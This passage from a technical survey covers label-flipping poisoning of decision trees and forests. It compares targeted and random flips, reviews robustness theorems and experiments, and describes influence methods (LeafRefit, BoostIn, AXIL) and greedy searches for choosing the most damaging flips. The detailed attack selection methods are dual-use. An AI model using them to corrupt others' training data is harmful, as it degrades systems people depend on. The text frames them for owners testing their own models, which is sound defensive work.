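Adding trees shrinks the second term but not the first. The formula covers only random variation, not deliberately chosen label flips that push most of the trees in the same direction.

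Besides setting a minimum leaf size, another way to meet the large-sample condition is to change the impurity measure. Wilton and Ye (2023), in *Robust Loss Functions for Training Decision Trees with Noisy Labels*, show that a tree using misclassification impurity stops splitting a node once no candidate split would give either child a different majority class from the node's. A tree using Gini impurity or entropy keeps splitting as long as some split produces children with different class shares, which is nearly always possible in noisy data. Even with single-record leaves allowed, misclassification impurity usually did well under heavy noise, though it sometimes stopped splitting too early when the labels were clean. Wilton and Ye therefore built a measure that can be adjusted to behave more or less like misclassification impurity, and tuned it on a held-out fifth of the noisy training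 data. Across six datasets, it was almost always among the best measures for single trees. The noise was all random, so the results don't show how the measure would perform against labels flipped by an attacker.

### What concentration buys

Suppose a training set has 1,000 records, and one leaf holds 20 of them, all with the same label. Flipping 11 of those 20 labels reverses the leaf's prediction and changes only 1.1% of the training labels. If every label in the training set is instead flipped with probability 0.2, about 200 labels change, but the chance that 11 or more of them are in this leaf is about 0.0006. If only 11 labels are flipped at random, an average of 0.22 of them are in the leaf.

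The advantage of targeted flips over random ones depends heavily on leaf size. Suppose the tree divides the 1,000 records into pure leaves of equal size, and the splits stay fixed. The table compares random flips at 20% with 200 flips that an attacker concentrates in one leaf after another.

| Records per leaf | Flips to reverse one leaf | Chance that 20% noise reverses a given leaf | Share of records in reversed leaves, random | Share of records in reversed leaves, concentrated |
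|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.058 | 5.8% | 33% |
| 20 | 11 | 0.0006 | 0.06% | 36% |
| 50 | 26 | 0.0000005 | 0.00005% | 35% |

With one record per leaf, concentrating the flips reverses no more of the data than random errors do, because every wrong label already reverses its own leaf. An attacker can still gain by choosing leaves that cover more of the input space, or flips that change a split. Larger leaves almost eliminate the damage from random errors but allow concentrated flips to reverse more of the data, because flipping slightly more than half of a leaf's labels reverses the whole leaf. Large leaves therefore give a tree its best results in random-noise tests while leaving it open to a concentrated attack.

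A larger leaf requires more flips, which still matters if the attacker can make only a handful, but matters much less if they can change 1% of the data. Holding the splits fixed is a simplification, since the flips may also move a split above the leaf.

### When the attacker can change anything

*Popular decision tree algorithms are provably noise tolerant* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives a stronger result that allows for an adversary. In its model, called nasty noise, an attacker looks at the training set and replaces any share $\eta$ of the records with records of their choice, features and labels included, so label flipping is a special case.

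Their theorem assumes that, in the clean data, at least one available split at every node the tree might reach is at least weakly correlated with the true label. Formally, if $h$ indicates which side of the split a record falls on and $y$ is its label, then $|\text{Cov}(h, y)| \ge \gamma\,\text{Var}(y)$ for some fixed $\gamma > 0$. If $\eta$ is at most about $\varepsilon\gamma$, a tree that grows large enough has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ on clean data, with high probability.

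The proof bounds the gain that remains after poisoning. Replacing a share $\eta$ of a node's records changes the covariance by at most $2\eta$ and the variance by at most $\eta$. Some split at the node therefore keeps a covariance of at least $\gamma\,\text{Var}(y) - 3\eta$, and its gain is at least 16 times the square of its covariance (with Gini impurity scaled to peak at 1). An attacker with a small budget cannot remove the useful splits at every node at once, so impurity keeps falling as the tree grows, until the error is low.

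The constants are too large for the theorem to serve as a practical guarantee. The proof bounds the error by roughly $12\eta/\gamma + \eta + \varepsilon$. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and 1% of the records corrupted, the first term alone is 1.2, which exceeds the maximum possible error rate of 1. With 0.1% corrupted, that term falls to 0.12, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the proof also requires a tree with about $e^{2500}$ leaves. Real trees may do far better, and the theorem is more useful as an explanation of why small amounts of corruption need not ruin greedy training.

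Blanc and colleagues also show that the budget the theorem tolerates is close to the best possible. They construct a label that depends on a modest number of features, each only weakly correlated with it. The attacker replaces a small share of the records with ones in which all of those features point to the wrong label, so each planted record weakens every useful correlation. At the right share, the correlations cancel exactly and every split has zero gain. The algorithm can then split on irrelevant features and may need a number of leaves that grows exponentially with the number of features. This attack needs a budget only a logarithmic factor above the tolerated one.

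Even a tight version of the theorem would not protect a chosen region, because it limits only the error averaged over all inputs. If the 20-record leaf above receives 2% of the inputs, reversing its prediction adds at most two percentage points to the overall error. A guarantee of 5% error could hold while two such leaves gave the wrong answer every time. Under the 2016 theorem, the tree itself stays the same, which would protect every region, but the theorem applies only if nobody chose the errors. Blanc and colleagues leave forests and boosted trees to future work.

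### Why the random-flip experiments disagree

In published experiments, the effect of random label flips ranges from almost no damage to a steady collapse. Most of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the number of classes, the size of the leaves and the range of noise levels tested.

Random label errors did almost no damage to the random forests in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. The experimenters trained forests of 100 trees on 8,000 images from each of two datasets. To add errors, they picked records uniformly at random and gave each one a random wrong label. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, forest accuracy fell from 0.9475 with clean labels to 0.9400 with 20% of labels flipped, a difference of 15 of the 2,000 test images. The experiment used a single random seed.

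MNIST has ten classes, which makes random flips much weaker. At 20% noise a group of images of the digit 3 keeps 80% correct labels, and each of the nine wrong digits gets only about 2.2%. Wrong votes rarely agree with one another. With $K$ classes and flips spread evenly over the wrong ones, the same algebra as before shrinks the Gini gain by

$$\left(1 - \frac{rK}{K - 1}\right)^2,$$

which at $r = 0.2$ is 0.36 for two classes but 0.60 for ten. Wilton and Ye prove that, given enough records, a leaf's majority survives any noise rate below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes. An attacker who sends all the flips to the same wrong digit gives up none of this strength, so a ten-class random test understates the danger by more than a two-class one.

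In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, Bhargava and Stamp (2025) trained ten kinds of model to sort 8,054 malware samples into seven families, and flipped between 10% and 100% of the labels in each family. Their random forest started at about 98% accuracy or higher, then fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were flipped, and they rank it as the least robust of their models. A support vector machine, which separates classes with a wide margin, was almost unaffected until more than 60% of the labels were wrong.

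The paper's introduction describes flipping labels in the test set, but its account of the experiments describes flipping them in the training set. If the test labels had been flipped, a straight-line fall in accuracy would not show that a classifier had got worse, since even a perfect one scores about 40% when 60% of the test labels are wrong. The support vector machine kept its high score, which is good evidence that the flips were in the training data, because it could not have done so against wrong test labels.

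With seven classes, large leaves should tolerate up to 86% label noise, so the number of classes does not explain the forest's drop in accuracy. The imbalance between families does not explain it either, because the four small families together make up only 3% of the data and can hardly affect overall accuracy. The imbalance is severe, though. The smallest family, Harebot, has 53 samples and the largest has 4,360. If the flipped labels spread evenly over the other families, a 10% rate puts the Harebot label on about 130 samples from the three large families, compared with 48 Harebot samples that keep their correct label.

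Leaf size is a more likely cause. Fully grown trees come close to copying the label of one nearby training record. A model that does this is wrong about as often as the labels are, so its accuracy falls in a straight line as more labels are flipped. The paper's standard gradient-boosting model, which sums the outputs of shallow trees, lost little accuracy under the same flips. This explanation is a conjecture, because Bhargava and Stamp do not state their forest's leaf size or number of trees.

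Results on network-intrusion data lie in between. In *Deep Behavioral Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms Against Data Poisoning*, Paracha, Arshad and colleagues flipped 5% to 25% of the labels at random in four two-class datasets. On UNSW-NB15, flipping 15% reduced a single tree's accuracy by 15.04% and a forest's by 8.5%. On BotDroid, a much smaller dataset, the same rate reduced the forest's accuracy by 5.2%. The single tree's loss on UNSW-NB15 almost equals the share of wrong labels, as in the one-record row of the table above. Averaging across trees removes some of that loss in the forest, but with only two classes, all the wrong votes on a record go to the same class.

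They also measured how much each feature contributed to the tree. On BotDroid, the leading feature's share fell from 0.90 to 0.61 with 10% of labels flipped, and on UNSW-NB15, three features with unequal shares ended up nearly equal. This is consistent with the theorem because the early splits can stay the same while the tree adds many more below them to separate the wrong labels, using whichever features happen to work.

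The results at the highest noise rate are harder to trust. Paracha and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 14.42% for single trees when 25% of labels are flipped, but also an accuracy of 42.74% on UNSW-NB15, apparently at the same rate. These figures could both be right only if accuracy fell surprisingly little on the other datasets.

### A study that chose records by confidence

One intrusion-detection study, *FortiNIDS* (Alajaji, 2025), comes close to comparing chosen flips with random ones. Alajaji sampled 12,000 benign and 25,000 attack records from a denial-of-service traffic dataset and trained a forest and a gradient-boosted model on 80% of them. In one arm, Alajaji relabelled 30% of the benign training records, chosen by model confidence, as malicious. In the other, called random poisoning, Alajaji added random noise and shifts to the features of half of all training records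 and flipped up to 90% of labels.

The confidence arm changes about 2,900 labels, or 10% of the training set. The random arm changes 14,800 records, around five times as many, and also alters features. The forest's accuracy fell from 99.47% to 91.83% in the confidence arm and to 90.59% in the random arm. Although these drops are similar, the design cannot establish that choosing by confidence does much more damage per record.

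Part of the difficulty is that the first arm flips labels in only one direction. If benign records become malicious with probability $s$ and malicious records never change, the malicious share of a group goes from $p$ to $s + (1 - s)p$. The difference between two children is multiplied by $1 - s$ and the Gini gain of every split by $(1 - s)^2$, so once again the ranking of splits does not change. But the labels of mixed leaves can change, because at $s = 0.3$ a leaf is labeled malicious if its true malicious share is above 0.29, instead of 0.5. One-sided flips therefore produce false alarms even when the records are chosen at random. To isolate the effect of confidence, the random arm would have had to relabel a random 30% of the benign records and no others.

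(The same calculation applies to any pair of error rates for the two classes that add up to less than 1. Ghosh and colleagues did not prove this case, but they tested rates of 40% and 20% on four synthetic datasets and found that trees kept an accuracy above 97%. The true classes in those datasets did not overlap, so leaves were nearly pure and a shifted threshold did little harm.)

Alajaji also does not say whether the attack targeted records with high or low confidence, and the listed steps of the attack do not include confidence at all. The results conflict as well. According to an earlier passage, the relabelling lowered the forest's F1 score by only 1.5 points. The false-alarm rate after the same attack is just over 20% in one place and 71.8% in another. About a third of the test records are benign, so a false-alarm rate of 71.8% would keep accuracy below 77% and cannot belong to the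 same model as the reported accuracy of 91.83%.

Alajaji then tried a filter called Reject on Negative Impact, which discards training data if including it lowers accuracy on a validation set by more than 1%. Filtering raised the forest's accuracy to 96.78% after the relabelling, with false alarms below 7%, and to 95.88% after the random poisoning. It raised the boosted model's accuracy after the relabelling from 87.42% to more than 94.6%. The other defence, retraining on deliberately disturbed inputs, did not help the forest trained on relabelled data, but it brought the boosted model back to 96.4%.

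The filter's results depend on details that the paper leaves out. One wrong label among 29,600 would almost never change accuracy by 1%, so a filter that tested records one at a time would let nearly all of them through. Filtering added only 18% to the training time, which rules out retraining the model once per record. The filter presumably tested records in batches, so its success would depend on how the poisoned records were distributed among the batches.

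### Comparing chosen and random flips at equal budget

A search of preprints found no test on tree models that flips the labels of the training records ranked highest by confidence and compares the damage with that from the same number of random flips. The closest is *Outlier-oriented poisoning attack* (2025), which flips the labels of the records farthest from the decision boundaries. With 15% of the labels flipped in Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, a single tree lost 12.28% of its accuracy and a forest lost 17.52%. The paper mainly compares kinds of model, so these figures do not show how much of the loss came from the choice of records.

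Comparing random and targeted flips across separate studies is suggestive at best. On the Spambase emails, Ghosh and colleagues' forest kept about 92% accuracy after 10% of the labels were flipped at random, whereas Calzavara and colleagues' forest fell to an F1 score of 0.70 after they chose which 10% to flip. But the forests had different numbers of trees and minimum leaf sizes, and accuracy and F1 measure different things.

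Owners can run the missing comparison on their own data. The random arm should flip the same number of labels from each class as the chosen arm, so that a difference in class balance does not distort the result. It should be repeated many times, since a single random draw may be unusually harmless or harmful. If the chosen flips were no different from random ones, the probability that they would do more damage than all of 99 random draws would be 1 in 100. A forest's accuracy also varies between trainings on identical data, so the owner should retrain the clean model several times to measure this variation. Besides overall accuracy, the owner should record the share of test predictions that change and the error within each decision region of the clean tree, which will show concentrated damage that has little effect on overall accuracy.

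A second control can separate the effect of confidence from the effect of concentration. It flips the same number of labels in each leaf as the chosen arm did, but picks the records within the leaf at random. In a single tree, a confidence ranking can consist largely of ties. In the example of 50 pure leaves, all 1,000 records have a confidence of 1. Breaking these ties at random scatters the flips across the training set and makes the attack identical to the random baseline, whereas breaking them by leaf lets the same 200 flips reverse 18 leaves.

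## Ranking training records by their influence on a tree model

To compare chosen label flips with random ones, a tester can score every training record by its influence on the model and flip the labels of the highest-scoring records. The methods for computing these scores differ in running time by a factor of more than 10,000, and nearly all the fast ones assume that changing a record never changes a split.

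### Retraining once for every record

Leave-one-out retraining removes each training record in turn and retrains the model without it. It is the reference method because it measures influence directly. The tester can store the retrained models and reuse them for any number of test records.

Leave-one-out, which retrains the model without each record in turn, is practical for a small dataset. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* reports that it took 3,064 seconds for boosted models on the Spambase emails with nothing running in parallel, or about 0.8 seconds for each of some 3,700 trainings. Testing groups of records takes much longer, since trying every pair at the same speed would take about 65 days.

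For a label-flip test, the tester should flip each label instead of removing the record. The number of trainings is the same, but the ranking can be quite different. Suppose a leaf holds $n$ records, a share $p$ of them have a given label, and the splits stay fixed. Changing one of the records with that label lowers its share by

$$\text{removal: } \frac{1-p}{n-1}, \qquad \text{flip: } \frac{1}{n}.$$

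Region B of the small tree has 180 negatives among 200 records. Removing a negative there lowers the negative share by 0.0005, while flipping its label lowers the share by 0.005, ten times as much. In a pure leaf, removing a record doesn't change the share. A removal ranking therefore puts confidently classified records near the bottom, even though flipping any record in a leaf moves the share by the same amount.

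A random forest's results vary from one training run to the next. Fixing the random seed reduces this noise more when measuring the effect of flipping a label than when measuring the effect of removing a record. A flip leaves the number of records unchanged, so each tree can draw the same bootstrap sample as before, while a removal usually changes every draw. Averaging over several seeds reduces the remaining noise, but training time grows in proportion to the number of seeds.

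### Refitting the leaves without moving the splits

*Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* introduced two methods, LeafRefit and LeafInfluence. Both avoid searching for new splits by keeping the existing ones fixed and computing only how the leaf values change.

In a boosted model, each leaf holds a number that the model adds to the score of any record that reaches it. Let $g_i$ and $h_i$ be the first and second derivatives of the loss on record $i$ with respect to its current score. Modern boosting libraries set the value of a leaf to

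$$\theta = -\eta \, \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{leaf}} g_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{leaf}} h_i + \lambda},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, which scales down each tree's contribution, and $\lambda$ is a constant that shrinks the values of small leaves. With two classes and the usual log loss, $g_i = p_i - y_i$ and $h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the current probability of the positive class and $y_i$ is 1 for a positive record and 0 for a negative one.

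LeafRefit applies this formula again, tree by tree:

1. Remove the record from its leaf in the first tree, or flip its label there, and recompute the leaf value.
2. Add the change to the running score of every record in that leaf.
3. In the next tree, recompute $g$ and $h$ for the records whose scores have changed, then recompute the value of every leaf that contains one of them.
4. Continue to the last tree, and run the test record through the refitted model.

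For example, a leaf in the first tree might hold four positives and one negative, all starting from a probability of 0.5, with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The sum of $g$ is −1.5 and the sum of $h$ is 1.25, so the leaf value is 0.12. Removing a positive lowers it to 0.10, and flipping a positive lowers it to 0.04. After the flip, all five records enter the second tree with a probability of 0.51 instead of 0.53. If the second tree sends them to three different leaves, all three leaf values change, and so do the scores of every other record in those leaves. By the tenth tree, the change may have reached most of the training set. This cascade makes LeafRefit computationally intensive. A random forest has no cascade, so refitting takes one small correction per tree.

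LeafInfluence replaces the recomputation with a derivative. It gives each record a weight $w_i$, normally 1, and calculates how fast each leaf value changes as the weight does. Leaving out $\eta$ and $\lambda$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{\mathbb{1}[i \in \text{leaf}]\,(g_i + h_i \theta) + \sum_{j \in \text{leaf}} (h_j + k_j \theta)\, J_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in \text{leaf}} h_j}.$$

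The first term in the numerator is the record's direct effect on its own leaf. The second is the cascade, where $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which record $j$'s running score has changed so far and $k_j$ is the third derivative of the loss. In the five-record leaf, the formula predicts that removing a positive record lowers the value by 0.016, but the true fall is 0.020. They differ because removing a record changes its weight from 1 to 0, while a derivative describes only a very small change.

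The two papers give different running times for scoring every training record with LeafInfluence. With $T$ trees and $n$ records, the 2018 paper gives $O(Tn^2)$ and the 2022 comparison gives $O(Tn^3)$. Scoring one record takes one pass over the training set per tree, which supports the lower figure. In practice, both methods took longer than retraining the model once per record on all 13 datasets small enough to try, probably because the boosting libraries are so well optimised.

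### Methods that skip most of the cascade

The fastest fix is to follow the cascade only through the changed record and ignore its effect on other records' scores. This single-point version of LeafInfluence gives a training record influence only in trees where it shares a leaf with the test record. Scoring all the records takes about $Tn$ steps.

BoostIn, which the 2022 comparison introduced, also counts only shared leaves. It adapts TracIn, a method for neural networks that adds up how much each training step on a record reduces the loss on a test record. In a boosted model each tree acts as a training step, so BoostIn adds up one term per tree:

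$$\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_e) = \sum_{t \,:\, \text{same leaf}} \frac{\partial \ell(y_e, f_t(x_e))}{\partial f_t(x_e)} \cdot \eta \, \frac{g_{t,i} + h_{t,i}\theta_t}{\sum_{j} h_{t,j} + \lambda}.$$

The first factor is the slope of the test record's loss after tree $t$, and the second is the training record's approximate effect on the shared leaf. Single-point LeafInfluence uses the slope at the end of training for every tree, while BoostIn uses the slope at each stage, so its score also includes a record's help early on, when the test record's loss was still high.

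Two other methods are based on similarity between records. TreeSim scores two records only by how often they share a leaf, giving small leaves more weight, and makes the score positive if their labels match and negative if they differ. TREX uses the same leaf memberships to fit a simpler model that imitates the boosted one and breaks each prediction down into contributions from the training records. SubSample is the only other method in the comparison that lets the splits change. It trains 4,000 models on random 70% samples of the data, then compares the test loss of models trained with a given record and models trained without it.

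The table gives the time in seconds, including set-up, to score every training record against one test record on Spambase (4,601 records) and a credit-card dataset (30,000 records).

| Method | What it recomputes | Spambase | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Whole model, once per record | 3,064 | 3,250 |
| SubSample | Whole model, 4,000 times | 2,724 | 449 |
| LeafRefit | Leaf values, full cascade | 7,935 | 35,359 |
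| LeafInfluence | Leaf derivatives, full cascade | 6,313 | 33,430 |
| Single-point LeafInfluence | Leaf derivatives, no effect on other records | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| BoostIn | Leaf derivatives and test loss, tree by tree | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TREX | Simpler model of leaf membership | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| TreeSim | Shared leaves only | 0.12 | 0.07 |

### How well the rankings predict damage

The 2022 comparison tested the methods on 22 datasets (13 with two classes, one with seven, and eight with a numerical target) and four boosting libraries. Each test changed the records that a method ranked highest, retrained the model from scratch and measured the result. Retraining makes the test fair even for methods that assume fixed splits. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence could run only on the 13 smaller datasets, and the rankings below cover only those.

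| Test | Share of training set | Best methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remove records that help one prediction | 0.1% to 2% | LeafRefit, then BoostIn and LeafInfluence |
| Change labels to alter one prediction | 0.1% to 2% | LeafRefit, then LeafInfluence, TREX and TreeSim |
| Remove records that help overall | 5% to 50% | BoostIn and single-point LeafInfluence |
| Randomise labels that help overall | 5% to 50% | BoostIn |
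| Find labels that are already wrong | 5% to 30% inspected | BoostIn and single-point LeafInfluence |

The second and fourth tests are the closest to poisoning. In the second, the target was one of 100 randomly chosen test records per dataset, and the new label was the opposite of the model's prediction. In the fourth, which amounts to an availability attack, the methods scored training records by their total influence on a tenth of the test set, and the damage was measured on the rest. BoostIn did best in the fourth test by loss, and TreeSim did about as well by accuracy. A tester who cares about the number of wrong predictions can therefore use either method, and both take little compute.

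Among removals that affect the whole test set, those chosen by BoostIn raised the loss about 2.2 times as much as random removals, and those chosen by single-point LeafInfluence about 1.7 times as much. These are averages over budgets of up to half the training set, far more than the 10% that Calzavara and colleagues consider realistic, so they are weak evidence of what a small budget can do.

Leave-one-out did surprisingly poorly, only slightly better than random at choosing records to remove for a single prediction. When the experimenters removed records one at a time, its first choice raised the test loss more than any other method's first choice, as it must by definition. But removing its top two records did less damage on average than removing the top one alone. The first removal often changed the structure of the trees, so the second record's score, calculated on the original trees,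 was out of date. Recalculating the scores after every removal improved all the methods, including leave-one-out, but BoostIn and LeafRefit still overtook it as the number of removals grew.

In the comparison, assuming fixed splits gave better estimates for groups of records. This makes sense if the structural effects of separate changes tend to interfere with one another while their effects on shared leaves add up. Structural changes could still be harmful, because the experiment scored records singly and combined the top ones, whereas an attacker can search for flips that work together to replace a particular split. For a budget of one or two flips, retraining is the better guide. For larger budgets, a tester can start from BoostIn or LeafRefit, then retrain to measure the damage. An attacker could do at least as much damage as this test finds, so it helps to try several rankings and keep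 the most damaging result.

### Exact weights and local Shapley values

Two recent lines of work improve on these methods in different ways. Geertsema and Lu (2023), in *AXIL*, which they revised in 2026, show that some tree models allow an exact answer under fixed splits, with no derivative approximation. In a single tree that predicts probabilities, the prediction for a record is the average of the 0/1 labels in its leaf, so each label in the leaf has a weight of one over the leaf size. A forest that averages probabilities also averages these weights:

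$$k_{ij} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\mathbb{1}[j \text{ is in the leaf that } i \text{ reaches in tree } t]}{\text{number of records in that leaf}}.$$

With bootstrap samples, a record that appears twice in a tree counts twice. If the splits stay the same, flipping the label of record $j$ changes the forest's probability for record $i$ by exactly $k_{ij}$. This is not true of forests that count votes, because a tree's vote can stay the same when the class shares in its leaf change.

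Boosting with squared error, the usual choice for predicting numbers, also has exact weights. If $W_t$ is the operation that replaces each record's value with the average of its leaf in tree $t$, the matrix of weights grows by

$$K_t = K_{t-1} + \eta\, W_t (I - K_{t-1}).$$

Each tree adds a share of what the earlier trees left unexplained, and this recursion accounts for that dependence across all the trees. Running it backwards from a single prediction takes about $Tn$ steps. With 100 trees and a million records, explaining ten predictions took 11.8 seconds. The result does not hold for boosted classifiers trained with log loss, because their starting score is the log-odds of the positive class, which is not a weighted sum of the labels.

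Geertsema and Lu also tested whether the weights predict how much a prediction changes when records are removed and the model is retrained. On 20 regression datasets, they removed the 0.1% to 2% of records ranked most influential for a given prediction and measured the change. Their ranking caused the largest average change on 14 datasets and was statistically tied with the best method on four more. On a dataset of Titanic passengers, the average change was 14.0 with their ranking, 9.8 with TREX, 7.2 with BoostIn and 1.3 with random removal. The experiment removed records from boosted regression models, so it only indirectly supports using the weights to choose which labels to flip in a forest. The weights are still the obvious first ranking for a forest's owner to try, because they take little compute.

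The other approach uses the Shapley value, from game theory, to account for interactions between records. Leave-one-out may give two identical records a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. The Shapley value instead averages a record's effect over every possible subset of the other records, some of which lack the duplicate. Calculating this exactly would require training a model on every subset. *Local Shapley* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by considering only the training records that reach the parent of the test record's leaf, and by training on each subset only once.

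Restricting the calculation to nearby records cut the number of trainings for a decision tree on the Iris dataset from 2.8 million to 0.2 million and made the calculation 13 times as fast. Across four kinds of model, the correlation with the full Shapley values ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. But 200,000 trainings for a dataset of 150 flowers is still more than a thousand times as many as leave-one-out needs. The restriction can also miss influential records. A record on the other side of the root split from the test record gets a score of zero, although flipping its label might change that split and send the test record down a different path. Yang and colleagues bound the error of their approximation by assuming that outside records have only small, additive effects, but this assumption fails when two splits are nearly tied.

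### When a flip replaces a split

All the fast methods above miss changes in tree structure, which are what make targeted poisoning of trees effective. The 2018 paper measured the effect of this omission on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income. The experimenters sampled 2,000 training records whose removal changed the structure of at least one tree and 2,000 whose removal changed none. They then compared LeafRefit's ranking with the true ranking from retraining, using a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and gives the most weight to the top of the list.

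LeafRefit scored 1.00 for records that left the tree structure unchanged and 0.10 for records that changed it. Shortcuts in the cascade did not affect the second score. The crudest version also scored 0.10 on records that changed the structure, but only 0.38 on the others. LeafInfluence scored 1.00 on both groups, but against a different standard, the effect of an infinitely small change in a record's weight. Such a change almost never moves a split, so that score does not show how well LeafInfluence predicts the effect of removing a record or flipping its label.

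The two answers can differ considerably. Suppose 401 records each have two features with values 0 or 1, and the tree may split only once.

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ | 90 | 10 |
| $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ | 51 | 50 |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ | 50 | 50 |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ | 10 | 90 |

Splitting on $x_1$ gives a Gini gain of 0.0806 and splitting on $x_2$ gives 0.0786, so the tree splits on $x_1$. Flipping the label of one of the 51 positives in the second group swaps the two gains exactly, so the retrained tree splits on $x_2$. The next table gives the predicted probability of the positive class for each kind of input.

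| Input | Before the flip | Fixed-split estimate | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.700 |
| $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$ | 0.701 | 0.697 | 0.299 |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 1$ | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.299 |

For an input in the second group, the true change is 81 times the estimate. For inputs in the third group, the estimate is zero because they don't share a leaf with the flipped record, but their prediction still changes from negative to positive. Flipping one label out of 401 reverses the predicted label for half the training set.

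The fixed-split score also fails to identify the records where flipping the label would change the split. The leaf for $x_1 = 0$ contains 141 positives, and flipping any of them has the same estimated effect. But flipping one of the 51 in the second group replaces the split, while flipping one of the 90 in the first group does not, because those 90 are on the same side of both splits.

The example depends on the tree being limited to one split. If the tree could split again, either order would produce the same four groups, and the fixed-split estimate would be exact. Real trees usually have many features and too little depth to use them all, so the choice of an early split matters more. In the 2022 comparison, the tuned XGBoost models had maximum depths between two and seven.

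A fast ranking that assumes fixed splits can miss records whose flipped labels would change a split. A tester can therefore add a second list of candidates, made up of records that could change the split at a node holding a large share of the data. The tester can find these by comparing the gains of the best few splits at the node, then measure each record's true effect by flipping its label and retraining. Calzavara and colleagues reduce the computation by retraining only the sub-tree that a flip disturbs, which doesn't require assuming that splits stay fixed.

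### Confidence, margin and entropy as substitutes

Confidence takes even less computation than TreeSim. With two classes, the margin $2P - 1$ ranks records in the same order as the confidence $P$ in the correct label. Entropy is the same at $P = 0.9$ and $P = 0.1$, so it cannot distinguish a record that the model gets confidently right from one that it gets confidently wrong. With three or more classes, the three measures can all rank records differently. For example, probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have a larger margin than 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which suggests more certainty, even though their higher entropy suggests less.

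The best evidence for confidence comes from experiments that look for labels that are already wrong. In the 2018 paper, the experimenters flipped 3,500 or 4,000 random labels in each of three datasets and ranked the training records by how strongly the model favoured the opposite label. This simple score found the flipped labels better than any influence method, though LeafRefit and LeafInfluence came close. In the 2022 comparison, which flipped 40% of labels, checking the records with the highest training loss first worked nearly as well as BoostIn. (For a classifier, high loss means low confidence in the recorded label.)

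*Data-OOB* (2023) gives similar results for a score computed from out-of-bag predictions, which come only from models that never trained on the record. The score identified mislabelled records better than several Shapley-value methods in almost all the experiments.

All of these experiments involve finding suspicious labels, which tend to have low confidence. An attacker starts with mostly correct labels and needs to know which ones would do the most damage if they were wrong, so success at finding suspicious labels is weak evidence that a method would work for an attacker. Confidence is also limited as a way to find harmful records, because it gives each record the same score regardless of which prediction is being examined. The 2018 paper took the 50 test records that label noise had hurt most and tried to repair the prediction for each one by removing training records. The influence methods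 did far better at this than the confidence score.

The formula for BoostIn helps explain why the model's confidence on a record is a poor predictor of the effect of flipping that record's label. For a positive record, $g = p - 1$, which is close to zero if the model is confident, so removing the record has little effect. Flipping its label changes $g$ to $p$, an increase of 1 however confident the model is, and does not change $h$. If the splits stay the same, the first-order effect of a flip therefore depends on which leaves the record shares with the test record and on the sum of $h$ in those leaves. This may be why TreeSim, which uses little besides shared leaves, did well when the task was to change labels.

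Confidence does matter at the leaf level. A record with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.09 to the sum of $h$, and one with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.25. A flip therefore moves the score of a confident leaf nearly three times as far as that of an uncertain leaf of the same size. But the confident leaf also starts further from the point where its prediction changes, so the larger movement may not change the label.

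An owner who wants to use confidence as a shortcut should therefore check it first. The owner can draw 300 training records at random, retrain the model once for each record with only that record's label flipped, and calculate the rank correlation between confidence and the number of predictions that change. At the speed measured on Spambase, this would take about four minutes.

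## Testing the worst loss of overall accuracy

An influence ranking scores each training record separately, but the worst loss of accuracy depends on which records an attacker flips together, and there are too many combinations to check them all. With 1,000 training records and a budget of 10 flips, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible sets. A computer that trained and scored a million trees per second would need roughly eight billion years to try every set.

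Testers search for a damaging set of changes to the training data without proving that it is the worst one, so the loss they find is a lower bound on the worst possible loss. A large loss shows that the model is vulnerable, but a small one does not show that it is safe, because the search may have been weak.

### Greedy search and what it misses

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, describe a greedy search for label flips:

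1. Flip one training label, retrain the model and measure its error on a separate validation set.
2. Restore the label and do the same for every other record.
3. Keep the flip that raised the error most.
4. Start again from the poisoned data, skipping records already flipped, until the budget runs out.

The tests used linear classifiers with only 100 training records, where choosing 20 flips requires training the classifier 1,810 times. Those 20 flips multiplied the average error by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 4.5 on the Spambase emails and 6.0 on images of the digits 1 and 7.

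The number of trainings is roughly the number of records times the number of flips. Calzavara and colleagues estimate that 5,000 records and 500 flips would require training up to 2.5 million trees. A forest of 100 trees would need 100 times as many.

Greedy selection gives the exact answer for some models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) covers a case in which each label flip reduces the gap between two classes' scores by its own fixed amount. Taking the flips in order, largest reduction first, until the gap closes gives the smallest number of flips needed.

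The accuracy of a tree model does not add up in this way, even if the splits never move. Suppose one pure leaf has five training records and receives 40 validation records, while three other leaves each have one training record and receive five validation records. Every validation record has its leaf's label, and the attacker can flip three training labels. In the first round, a flip in the large leaf changes no prediction and a flip in a small leaf causes five errors, so greedy search chooses a small leaf. After three rounds it has caused 15 errors, whereas three flips in the large leaf would have caused 40.

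The same problem can arise when flips change a split. In the 1,100-record node from earlier, it takes 46 flips to change the chosen split from $x \le 5$ to $x \le 4$. If the tree stops after that split, the first 45 flips change no predictions, so a search guided by accuracy cannot distinguish them from useless flips.

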